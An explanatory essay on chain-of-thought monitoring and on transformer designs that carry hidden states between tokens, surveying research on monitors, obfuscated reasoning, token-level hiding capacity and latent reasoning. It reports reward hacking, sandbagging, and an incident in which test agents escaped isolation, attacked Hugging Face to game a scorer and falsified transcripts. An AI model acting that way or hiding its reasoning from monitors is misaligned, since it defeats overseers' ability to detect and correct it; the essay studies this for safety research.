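The hard part seems to be discovering the method. A model trained on long branches gets no useful signal until it performs every step correctly. Models trained only on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models that had learned on shorter branches could handle up to eight. On longer branches, their wrong answers were often nodes on the correct branch, as if they had started tracing the path and stopped too soon.

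Xu and colleagues see the low limits as support for chain-of-thought monitoring, because models that can't find long hidden strategies may have to write their steps down. But a limit that comes from training is less secure than one that comes from the number of layers, because a developer could raise the training limit without changing the architecture. They could include easier problems in training, or first teach the steps in text and then gradually remove the text. Xu and colleagues used the second method to get their small transformer from three steps to six on stars with two branches.

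## What a reader of the chain of thought can rely on

If a model has to write down the steps it can't fit into a single pass, a reader has a chance to notice when those steps lead toward harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) builds a general case for monitoring on this idea. The paper has about 40 contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. A monitor, as the paper uses the term, is an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

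"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" gives two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought might work. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning (necessity), and models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it (propensity). It is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from each.

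The architecture forces a model to write out its reasoning only when the task requires it, and training can change any tendency to think out loud beyond that. Korbak and colleagues warn that future models could lose this tendency, for example if they learn that someone is monitoring their reasoning, or if training penalises long chains of thought.

### What the necessity argument needs

The architecture guarantees that any chain of computation longer than the number of layers passes through sampled tokens. For this to make monitoring reliable, three other things have to be true:

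- The most dangerous actions require more reasoning than a model can do in one pass.
- People, or the monitors that work for them, can understand the tokens.
- The reasoning that reaches the text includes the part that would reveal the danger.

Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks require long reasoning. Their examples are sabotage and a model copying its own weights out of its developer's systems, both of which involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But they consider it an open question whether dangerous actions in general require long reasoning, since some take little thought, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. Models can also complete increasingly long tasks without a chain of thought, so fewer tasks require written reasoning.

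Korbak and colleagues claim only that people can understand the tokens "by default", and that default comes from training. They also accept that, even on a hard task, the text might contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the model's internal states.

### Where tokens get their meaning

The proof that long chains must pass through tokens leaves room for private codes, such as the earlier example of writing "apple" for 15.

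Pre-training makes such a code unlikely, because the model learns to predict text that people wrote, and it predicts best if it uses each token roughly as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this as the key reason chains of thought are interpretable, and Sheffield and colleagues base their definition of a readable bottleneck on it.

Reinforcement learning then starts from a model that already uses words in the human way. In a common version, the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt receives a reward. Training adjusts the weights to increase

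A × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)]

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of one attempt, p is the probability the model gave each of them, and A measures how far the attempt's reward was above or below the average. If A is positive, every token in the attempt becomes more likely, including the tokens of the chain of thought.

A gradient update contains no information about how a particular token could have been more useful to the next pass. Gradients run from each token's probability back into the pass that produced it, and through attention into earlier positions. They don't run through the sampled token itself, because it is chosen from a fixed list and a token such as "fourteen" can't be adjusted slightly.

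If a vector replaced the token, gradients could pass through it, and training could adjust each of its numbers in whatever direction helped the next pass. Sheffield and colleagues consider this an especially likely way for a model's intermediate states to become hard to monitor, since nothing ties the adjustments to meanings that people understand. By contrast, reinforcement learning on tokens mainly explores the kinds of text the model learned to produce in pre-training.

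A private code also poses a coordination problem. Writing "apple" for 15 helps only if later passes already read it as 15, and training doesn't reward that reading until the model has started using the word that way. Training might still find such a code, but probably only through many small changes that each improved the reward.

### Abstract chain-of-thought

In ordinary models, tokens have human meanings and gradients don't pass through them, so it is hard to tell how much each property contributes to readability. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a method that separates the two. Its abstract chain-of-thought uses sampled tokens and passes no gradients through the sampling step, but the tokens have no meaning in any human language.

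The researchers, who work at IBM, added 64 new tokens to the vocabulary of an existing model, labelled with one or two letters. Before answering, the model has to write a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens and nothing else. Their embeddings are random at first, so a sequence of them is useless until training gives the tokens a role. The training has three steps:

1. The model processes a problem, a worked solution in ordinary language, a row of abstract tokens and the answer. A restriction on attention lets the abstract tokens read the worked solution but prevents the answer from reading it. The solution can therefore help with the answer only through what the model stores at the abstract positions.
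2. The researchers remove the worked solution. The model writes abstract tokens from the problem alone, then trains on those tokens followed by the correct answer.
3. After three rounds of steps 1 and 2, the model goes through reinforcement learning, with gpt-oss-20b scoring its attempts.

In the first round, the abstract tokens are chosen at random. From then on, the model writes its own.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The token counts are for MATH-500 and include both the reasoning and the response.

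| Version of Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens per problem | HotpotQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, reasoning in words | 82.4% | 1,205 | 51.1 |
| Trained on answers without reasoning | 85.8% | 394 | 51.3 |
| Trained on reasoning in words, then reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 | 58.1 |
| Trained with identical pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 | 49.0 |
| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 | 49.0 |
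| Abstract tokens, all three steps | 90.8% | 144 | 58.8 |

With all three steps, the model scored close to the best version that reasoned in words on MATH-500 while using less than a tenth of the tokens, and it scored slightly higher than that version on HotpotQA. With reinforcement learning alone, it did no better than the original model, which fits the coordination problem described above.

In a separate analysis, shuffling the abstract tokens reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, so their order mattered. Shuffling the steps of a chain of thought in words reduced accuracy somewhat more, from 92.6% to 81.6%. The trained model also used some abstract tokens far more often than others, in a pattern that resembles word frequencies in natural language. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reuses meaningful concepts, but frequencies alone don't show what any token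 stands for.

A sequence of 128 abstract tokens from a vocabulary of 64 can carry at most 128 × 6 = 768 bits, which is less than 50 ordinary tokens could carry in principle. The sequence is a forced interface in every sense used so far, and it is narrower than an ordinary chain of thought. But a person who reads it learns nothing about the reasoning, because the architecture doesn't force the model to use a human language. Sheffield and colleagues therefore exclude abstract tokens from their list of readable bottlenecks.

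The results don't show that abstract tokens can replace long written reasoning. Ramji and colleagues switched off the "thinking mode" in which Qwen3 models normally reason at length, so the word-based versions were not at their strongest. They also report that the trends held for vocabularies of one to 512 abstract tokens. Sequences made from a single token can differ only in length, so part of the gain may come from the extra positions or from the training itself.

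On the hardest mathematics test, problems from the 2025 AIME competition, the abstract version may have done much of its reasoning in words, in the text of its response. It scored 24.4%, and the version trained to reason in words scored 25.6%. The abstract version wrote an average of 3,438 tokens per problem, of which at most 128 could be abstract, so more than 3,300 must have been ordinary text in the response.

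### How well monitors work on ordinary models

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early demonstration of monitoring in a study of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Baker and colleagues' monitors caught frontier models' reward hacks on coding tasks with high reliability. The models' chains of thought often contained explicit statements of intent, such as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues cite the 2025 study as evidence that a monitor can catch more when it reads the chain of thought than when it sees only the model's actions.

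Other tests have been less encouraging. Bürger and colleagues describe mixed results for monitors that look for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities). In several studies, researchers added a hint or a source of bias to a question. The addition often changed the model's answer, but the chain of thought rarely mentioned it.

In 2025, Emmons and colleagues argued that these failures occurred on questions the model could answer without a chain of thought, so it could settle on an answer internally and then write a justification. They also argued that the model had to reveal its reasoning when a task was hard enough to require the chain. They tested this by checking, among other things, whether models could hide their reasoning about a particular topic. Bürger and colleagues report that monitoring was perfect or nearly perfect in the experiments where the chain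 was demonstrably necessary.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues, provides the most widely used set of tests. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of what a model does. As *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) explains, the monitor sees the chain of thought and some context about the task, but not the final answer. There are three kinds of test:

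- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint. If the change affects the model's behaviour, the monitor should be able to find its influence in the reasoning.
- Process tests use problems whose solutions require known steps, such as the lemmas in a proof, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome tests check whether the reasoning reveals a property of the final response.

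A good monitor has to catch real cases without raising too many false alarms, so several of the scores measure both. One of them, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and leaves 60% of harmless ones alone scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, even though it catches every real case, because it leaves no harmless cases alone.

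Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, as *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* notes. This suggests that pressure to shorten reasoning may make oversight harder.

Developers now use these tests to compare models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size. The two performed equally well on the process tests. Such a comparison can show whether monitorability has fallen from one model to the next, but not whether either model is monitorable enough to be safe.

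*The First Few Tokens Matter* tested how well 12 models could control their chains of thought when instructed to add something, change the style or leave something out, and compared this with how easy the models were to monitor. The relationship varied with the type of instruction and the type of test, so a model's skill at following one such instruction doesn't reliably predict how easy it is to monitor in general.

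### When the reasoning is necessary but incomplete

Bürger and colleagues tested whether a necessary chain of thought is always monitorable. Their main tasks were hard classification problems, such as identifying which of ten thyroid conditions a patient had from 22 facts about the patient. They removed one fact at a time from the prompt and measured how the model's answers changed.

Let p₁ be the rate of correct answers with the fact in the prompt, and p₀ the rate without it. Then

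R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the fact influenced. If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, at least a fifth of its correct answers depended on the fact. The researchers assume that such an influence is important enough for a monitorable chain to mention. They divide the share of correct answers whose chains use the fact in their reasoning by R, and cap the result at 1. A score below 1 means that the chains mention the influence less often than it must have occurred.

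To make sure the chain was necessary, the researchers included only cases where the correct answer had an output probability below 1% without one. They sampled 1,000 chains of thought each for p₁ and p₀, and calculated the scores from a second, independent batch. Another language model judged whether each chain had used the fact or only repeated it. Its labels agreed with the researchers' own in 93–95% of cases.

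On the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers. A medical record entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never treated either as a reason for the diagnosis. The same failure was also clear for age and sex on a second medical task, which had 48 possible conditions.

The model could not have reached the answer without the chain, so these failures can't be explained as justifications for an answer it had already reached. It might still have used the written reasoning for other parts of the problem and considered the patient's sex only at the end. To test this, the researchers took chains written without the fact, cut them off where the model had settled on an answer, and added the fact to the prompt while holding the model's internal state for the written reasoning fixed. This produced only about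 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have come in while the model was reasoning.

Bürger and colleagues don't settle how the influence works, but the access rule shows why the architecture would not have forced it into the text. The patient's sex is in the prompt, so every layer at every later position can read it from the cache. The patient's sex can therefore push many tokens slightly towards one diagnosis without the model having to send a conclusion about it from a late layer to an early one. The necessity argument applies to intermediate results that early layers need, not to information that was available to them all along.

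These results are compatible with those of Emmons and colleagues. Bürger and colleagues distinguish between a chain that is necessary for the answer and one that must devote many consecutive passes to what the monitor is looking for. They think Emmons and colleagues very likely tested the second kind, and expect monitoring to work there as long as enough passes are needed. Planning to sabotage a project might require a chain of the second kind, but a bias against certain patients could affect the answer without one.

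The experiments used models of at most 31 billion parameters, and the influences they measured were harmless. The method also can't detect false alarms, so a model that called every fact influential would get a perfect score. No one has yet measured which kinds of serious misbehaviour require enough dedicated reasoning to be visible in the chain of thought.

### How training can change the text

Pre-training gives tokens their human meaning, but later training can weaken it. Korbak and colleagues point out that a reward based only on the final answer does not favour readable reasoning. Earlier studies found that language models fine-tuned this way can drift from legible English. Ramji and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an open reasoning model that mixed languages in its chains of thought while its performance improved.

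A chain of thought can also be readable but have little effect on the model's answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to ensure that models depend more on the reasoning they write, or that this reasoning becomes easier to check.

Rewarding models for reasoning that looks good can make the chain of thought less reliable. Baker and colleagues found that when developers train a model against a chain-of-thought monitor, the model can learn to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that the monitor no longer flags. They recommended keeping the chain of thought out of the reward and training only against monitors that check the output alone.

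*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 ICLR paper, shows that this precaution can also fail, for two reasons. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may learn to produce safe-looking reasoning as well. Korbak and colleagues had anticipated this, because the same weights often produce both. Second, each token depends on the ones before it. This dependence makes chains of thought useful, but it also means that safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely. When that output earns a reward, the update makes every token in the attempt more likely, including the reasoning.

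The paper proposes a remedy for each problem. Together, the remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. Developers can therefore avoid some of the damage, but promising not to train directly on the chain of thought isn't enough.

Developers can also check the text during training. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it includes everything needed to reach the answer). These ratings are easy to obtain, but they measure only the written text. The chains in the thyroid experiment might have seemed legible and complete, because a reader could reach the diagnosis without knowing that the patient's sex had influenced it.

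### Reasoning logs in the Hugging Face investigation

Investigators have used chains of thought to study a serious real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original chains of thought.

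The chains of thought gave evidence of motives that the actions alone might not have revealed. Many agents had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They appeared to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it, and less to steal answers. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined in because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

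The agents' reasoning was in one respect a better record than the log of their actions. At least 20% of the agents expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions, all small-scale as far as the investigators could tell. But the agents didn't seem interested in altering their chains of thought, even though a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read those too. METR is unsure why, but raises the possibility that the agents learned not to worry about a scorer reading their chains of thought because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them.

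If that explanation is right, the reasoning stayed candid because of how OpenAI trained the models. Nothing in the architecture would have prevented the agents from treating their chains of thought as another record to manage.

The investigation also shows how hard such logs can be to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented some of what it found.

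METR examined the transcripts after the attack and didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards. The case is good evidence that chains of thought can help explain misbehaviour people already know about, but weaker evidence that a monitor would have stopped the attack in time. The monitor would have had to detect the danger during the run and prompt someone to act.

### Does a narrow channel help the reader?

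A sampled token can carry only about 17 bits, which might limit how much a model can conceal. To hide a long calculation in innocent-looking text, the model has to fit both the calculation and the innocent meaning into the same tokens. Most tokens in ordinary text are highly predictable, so they leave little room for the calculation.

But the small amounts of choice at each token add up. In the study of Qwen3-8B described earlier, about a fifth of the tokens had an entropy of at least 0.97 bits, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning left the model at least 190 bits of choice. The number 15 in the earlier calculation takes only four bits if the alternatives are the whole numbers from 0 to 15. Over the millions of tokens in some of the Hugging Face transcripts, the total would be hundreds of thousands of bits. Much of that choice goes into ordinary reasoning, and a model would have to learn to use the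 rest, but the channel's limited capacity alone doesn't prevent it from doing so.

Every token takes time and money to generate, and a model can do only a limited amount of work before it needs the next one. Because the channel is narrow, a model that packs more into each token has an advantage if training rewards short reasoning. The Hugging Face agents' reasoning was already clipped, as in "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts." An outsider can follow that sentence, but in some places METR's investigators were unsure what the agents meant.

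Abstract chain-of-thought shows how far compression can go when developers train for it. It also suggests that models don't easily learn such compression on their own. Ramji and colleagues needed several rounds of training on worked solutions before the abstract tokens became useful, and reinforcement learning alone failed. In the filler experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, reinforcement learning also failed to teach a model to do lasting hidden work behind unrelated text. All of these experiments were small compared with the training of a frontier model, so they are weak evidence about what much more training would do.

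Sheffield and colleagues describe another way such a skill could spread. A model capable of long chains of hidden reasoning might learn to conceal information in its text, and a standard transformer trained on that text might then pick up a skill it would not have discovered alone. They suggest that companies disclose when they train on the outputs of such models.

The case for a narrow channel therefore rests more on training than on capacity. At seventeen bits per token, a long text can still hide a good deal. Hiding is difficult because training can't adjust a token gradually, as it can a vector, and has to start from a model that uses words as people do. Pressure for shorter reasoning weakens this protection. A wider channel would reduce the need to compress, but it would move some of the reasoning out of the text and into vectors that people can't yet reliably read.

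## Architectures that feed hidden states back to the first layer

If the last layer could pass more than a sampled token back to the first, a model could carry its intermediate work forward in vectors instead of words. Researchers have built several architectures that allow this, but the way developers train transformers has been the main obstacle.

### Teacher forcing and its cost

During training, the software already has the whole text. For the sentence "Twice seven is fourteen", it feeds in the real word "is" at the third position, regardless of what the model would have written there, and scores the model on how much probability it gives to "fourteen". This method, called teacher forcing, allows the parallel training described earlier, in which the software runs each layer at every position at once.

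Feeding the top-layer state back to layer 1 would end that parallelism, because each position could be computed only after the one before it. For a text of 8,192 tokens and a model with 24 layers, the number of layer applications that must run one after another would grow from 24 to 196,608 (8,192 × 24). The total arithmetic would be about the same, but the chips would process only one position of each text at a time, leaving much of their capacity unused. The Feedback Transformer, introduced by Fan and colleagues in 2020, has to train sequentially in this way because every layer reads a memory built from all the layers at earlier positions. Wang and colleagues say that this limited how far it could scale.

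The architecture forces this bottleneck in the sense that no choice of weights in a standard transformer can send a late layer's result back to layer 1 except through a token. But developers choose this architecture largely because it trains in parallel, so an efficient way to train models with feedback would remove much of their reason for keeping it. The proof would still hold for standard transformers, but new models might use a different architecture.

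LIFT, a design by Tirosh and colleagues, avoids sequential training by preparing the vectors in advance. An existing language model must first process the training text to produce a next-token distribution for each position, and the researchers turn each distribution into a vector. The new model receives these vectors along with the tokens and learns to predict both the next token and the next vector. This is teacher forcing for vectors as well as tokens, and training stays fully parallel because all the inputs exist before it starts. When the model generates text, it feeds back its own predicted vectors.

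### COCONUT

In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced COCONUT, short for "chain of continuous thought". After the question, a special marker switches the model into a latent mode. In this mode, the vector from the last layer becomes the next input to layer 1 in place of a token's embedding, and the model doesn't sample tokens. After a set number of these steps, a second marker switches the model back to ordinary text, and it writes its answer.

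A pretrained model has never received hidden states as input, so Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 to use them in stages:

1. The model learns to solve problems with every reasoning step written out.
2. The researchers replace the first written step with one or two latent steps. They score the model only on the text that remains.
3. They replace the second written step in the same way, then the third, until the model does all its reasoning in vectors.

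The training data doesn't specify what the vectors should contain. Gradients from the remaining text pass back through the vectors and gradually adjust them to improve the predictions, which a sampled token would prevent. Each latent step has to finish before the next can start, so six latent steps require six passes in sequence before the software can score the answer. This is still practical for six steps, but it becomes impractical for thousands.

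On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, COCONUT scored 34.1%. The same model scored 42.9% with written reasoning and 16.5% with none. On ProsQA, which contains logic puzzles that require a search through a network of relations, COCONUT scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. Hao and colleagues suggested that a vector can represent several branches of a search at once, while a model reasoning in text has to follow one.

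Their control experiment weakens that explanation. When they replaced the vectors with identical pause tokens but kept the same staged training, the model still scored 96.6% on ProsQA but only 24.1% on GSM8K. The feedback therefore seems to have helped with the arithmetic in GSM8K, while the staged training accounts for nearly all of the gain on the ProsQA puzzles.

The later paper *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) reports that developers can train this kind of feedback with reinforcement learning, and that the latent step performs problem-specific computation that affects the answer. However, most of that computation happens at a single transition, when the model enters latent mode. If this holds more widely, models trained this way use little of their capacity for a long hidden chain.

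### Mixtures of token embeddings

Soft Thinking, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, stays closer to ordinary tokens and needs no training. During the reasoning phase, the model's next input is a blend of token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

x = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token and e₁ is its embedding, and so on. If the model gives "fourteen" a probability of 0.6 and "14" a probability of 0.4, layer 1 receives 0.6 times the first embedding plus 0.4 times the second. Standard decoding would discard the second option. Zhang and colleagues reported that accuracy rose by up to 2.48 percentage points and token use fell by up to 22.4%.

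A blend can pass on only information that affects the next-token probabilities. If a model had computed 15 but was about to write "so", the blend would carry nothing about the 15 to layer 1 unless the result had changed some token's probability. COCONUT's vector can also carry information that doesn't affect those probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues hoped that blends would let a model explore several lines of reasoning at once. Wu and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found that models mostly follow the most probable token in the blend, so Soft Thinking behaves much like always choosing the top token. They got better results by adding randomness to the blend weights, which lets the model follow different lines of reasoning on different attempts.

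This tendency makes sense for models pre-trained without blends. It might not last if developers trained models on blends, because the method allows a model to learn to use the smaller weights.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

COCONUT and Soft Thinking replace the sampled token during reasoning. The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps the token and adds a second route beside it. At every step the model samples a token as usual, then combines its embedding with the top-layer state that produced it:

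x(t) = W_H h(t−1) ⊙ σ(W_G e(t))

Here h(t−1) is the top-layer state from the previous position, e(t) is the new token's embedding, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The token therefore determines how much of each component of W_H h(t−1) reaches layer 1. If W_H h(t−1) is (4, −2) and the scaling factors for "fourteen" are (0.9, 0.1), layer 1 receives (3.6, −0.2).

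Wang and colleagues gave the hidden state the main role because they worried that the model would otherwise learn to ignore it. For most of its training, the model would run as an ordinary transformer, which needs only the token. They may not have needed to worry, since a smaller experiment that added the state and token inputs together showed no sign of this. In the trained model, W_H preserved 1,530 of the state's 1,536 dimensions, so the matrix is not a bottleneck.

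Wang and colleagues tested what layer 1 gains using short programs that set a variable to 0 or 1, ran some irrelevant operations, and ended with a colon. They trained a simple classifier to recover the variable's value from the input to layer 1 at the colon. The classifier did no better than chance with standard processing, but was right every time when the previous top-layer state was mixed in. Standard processing gave it nothing to work with because a colon has the same embedding in every program. They caution that the result shows the information is available, not that the model uses it to choose its next token.

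### Training with a few parallel passes

An exact calculation of the feedback would bring back the sequential cost. Wang and colleagues approximate it by running the whole text through the model more than once:

1. The first pass is an ordinary one, without feedback.
2. The software shifts every top-layer state one position to the right, combines it with the token there, and runs all the positions again in parallel.
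3. A third pass does the same with the states from the second.

In the third pass over "Twice seven is fourteen", the input for "fourteen" includes the second-pass state for "is", which depended on the first-pass state for "seven". Three passes therefore allow information to be fed back twice. During generation, it may be fed back thousands of times.

Errors can build up when a model feeds hidden states back to the first layer, because each state carries its errors into the next step, which may enlarge them. Sampling a token removes small errors, because layer 1 receives the same embedding for "fourteen" even if the vector that selected it was imprecise.

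Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. In one version, 75% of the training batches used one pass and 25% used two. This version worked well at two passes, but its predictions became unstable with more. In another version, 3% of the batches used three passes and 22% used two. This change kept the model's error flat for 30 passes, and its states remained stable even after 1,000.

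It isn't clear why 3% was enough, and the same mixture became unstable again in a longer run of 400 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues fixed this either by using four passes instead of three in the last stage or by using three passes throughout the final quarter of training. They describe the schedule as a heuristic.

The extra passes come late in training, so they increase total computation moderately. The mixture with 3% three-pass batches needs 0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28 times the computation of ordinary training. Using three passes throughout the final quarter raises this to 1.5 times. That increase is expensive for a frontier developer, but far less expensive than training one position at a time.

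### Results at one billion parameters

The table compares standard models with the 400-billion-token full-bandwidth model that used three passes in the final quarter. All the models had further training to follow instructions. The mathematics scores (GSM8K and MATH-500) are for a single attempt, and the programming scores (HumanEval and MBPP) estimate the chance that at least one of three attempts works.

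| Test | Standard, 400B tokens | Standard, 1T tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Feedback while writing | Feedback on the prompt too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 47.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 41.9% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% |

With the same weights, turning the feedback on improved all four scores, so the gains don't come only from extra training. Wang and colleagues report that their models match or approach standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. But the model in the table also used 1.5 times the computation per token, so the results are clearer evidence of a saving in data than in computation.

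The gains were also uneven. Before instruction tuning, feedback did not consistently help on MATH-500, and it made little difference on tests of writing and following instructions. The model often wrote shorter solutions when it had no examples to imitate, which is consistent with it keeping some of its intermediate work in the hidden state. This effect weakened after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training examples, which standard models had written, taught the model to spell out its reasoning again.

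### Attention Latent Feedback

The top layer may not be the best source of feedback, because its state is specialised for choosing the next token, which the next position receives anyway. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested each layer as the source in two small models and found that the best was layer 7 of 8 in one and layer 8 of 10 in the other.

Their design, Attention Latent Feedback, avoids having to choose. It treats the attention part and the feed-forward part of each layer as separate units, and lets every unit read the outputs of the previous position from its own depth upwards. The input to unit l at position t becomes

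(1 − ρ) × x(t, l) + ρ × Σ β(i) M(i) v(t−1, i), for all i ≥ l

where x(t, l) is the unit's normal input and v(t−1, i) is what unit i produced at the previous position. M(i) is a learned matrix that adapts this output for its new reader. The weights β(i) add up to one and depend on the content, as in ordinary attention, and ρ sets how much of the mixture comes from the previous position. (The full formula also rescales the mixture to the size of the normal input.) The design adds the previous top-layer state to the next token's embedding as well.

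Ordinary attention lets a unit use what earlier positions computed at lower depths. Attention Latent Feedback also supplies what they computed at the same depth or higher, which the access rule excludes. The final quarter of training uses two parallel passes.

Xiong and colleagues compared their design, Attention Latent Feedback, with the full-bandwidth transformer on mixture-of-experts models of 1.6 to 4.0 billion parameters. At the smallest size, a standard model would have needed 1.38 times as much training data to match Attention Latent Feedback and 1.18 times as much to match the full-bandwidth transformer. The second training pass raises total computation to about 1.25 times the standard amount. By these figures, Attention Latent Feedback used less computation than a standard model would need to match it, while the full-bandwidth transformer used slightly more. At the largest size,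 average accuracy across 17 tasks was 45.1% for the standard model, 46.3% for the full-bandwidth transformer and 47.0% for Attention Latent Feedback.

Most of the benefit came from nearby layers. A simplified version, in which each unit read a plain average of only the four nearest outputs, kept 89–94% of the improvement in prediction. The models activate at most 162 million parameters per token and were tested only on tasks with short answers, so the results don't show how the design affects long reasoning.

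### Adding feedback to an existing model

The full-bandwidth transformer and Attention Latent Feedback introduce their extra passes during pre-training, whereas *The Temporal Residual* (Cai, Zhu and Arora, 2026) adds feedback to a model that is already pre-trained. It gives Qwen3.5-4B-Base a second residual stream, which runs alongside the first and continues from each token to the next. Every attention and feed-forward layer reads a weighted sum of the two streams and writes to both. The weight on the second stream starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. The change adds 2,752 parameters to the model's 4.2 billion.

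After 5 billion tokens of further training, the modified model scored 7 percentage points higher than a standard version trained on the same data on the 2024 AIME problems, and 13 points higher on the 2025 problems. Its solutions on competition mathematics were 9–16% shorter. Fine-tuning required about 2.9 times as much computation per token, but the modified model still scored higher on these problems when the standard version received the same computation. On a broader set of easier tests, the two performed equally well at equal computation.

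In a smaller comparison, Cai and colleagues added earlier designs to the same model, and these did worse than the temporal residual. Two of them improved prediction at most 40% as much, and the full-bandwidth design did worse than the standard model in every setting they tried. They think this is probably because the full-bandwidth design needs far more data than their fine-tuning provided. Like Xiong and colleagues, they found that the middle of the network contributed most to what passed between tokens.

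### Two ways to count depth

Wang and colleagues say that feedback adds no asymptotic depth when the model generates text, but their measure includes chains of computation that pass through sampled tokens. Opaque serial depth counts only computation that avoids readable tokens, and feedback increases it from one forward pass to the whole generated sequence.

The full-bandwidth model has 24 layers, a stream of 1,536 numbers and a context of 8,192 tokens. By the approximate Redwood formula, a standard transformer of that size has a depth of 24 × (4 × 11 + 13 + 17) = 1,776 per pass. Before instruction tuning, the model's median solution on MATH-500 was 467 tokens. Over 467 passes, the longest chain of any kind has a depth of about 830,000 (467 × 1,776), with or without feedback.

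In the standard transformer, sampled tokens break that chain into unreadable stretches of at most 1,776. In the full-bandwidth transformer, the whole chain can run through the hidden state, so the unreadable stretch can be as long as the chain itself. Feedback leaves the total the same and removes the points at which someone could read it. (The prompt is an exception, because each extra pass over it adds depth by either count.)

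These figures are upper limits, and the earlier evidence from rebuilding the cache suggested that the full-bandwidth model made little use of long hidden chains. Cai and colleagues found that a model can learn to use such chains. They replaced part of the written reasoning in their training data with filler tokens, then tested the model on GSM8K with no visible reasoning. It solved 21% of the problems when it answered immediately and 40% after 1,024 filler tokens.

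A standard model trained in the same way gained nothing from filler tokens on any of the six tests. The modified model gained nothing from up to 16 filler tokens, and most of its improvement came between 64 and 1,024, as would be expected if it was working through a long chain of steps.

Setting the carried state to zero at the filler positions eliminated the gain. This control is less decisive than the comparison with the standard model, because the modified model depended on the carried state in general. Removing the state at every position reduced its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems in ordinary use from 70% to zero. The filler experiment also used a single training run of a variant design. Still, it is direct evidence that hidden chains can perform useful computation, at least in a model trained to use them.

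### Which tests each design fails

A sampled token in a standard transformer is a forced interface because it is the only path from the upper layers back to the lower ones, its format is fixed before training, and both facts hold for any weights. The table shows how each design changes these conditions and what can pass from its upper layers to its lower ones.

| Design | What travels down | Is there a route round the sampled token? | Is the format fixed before training? |
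|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT, in latent mode | The top-layer state | The state takes the token's place | No |
| Soft Thinking | A blend of token embeddings | The blend takes the token's place | Only in part |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | The token and the top-layer state | Yes | For the token only |
| Attention Latent Feedback | The token and the outputs of deeper layers | Yes, into every layer | For the token only |
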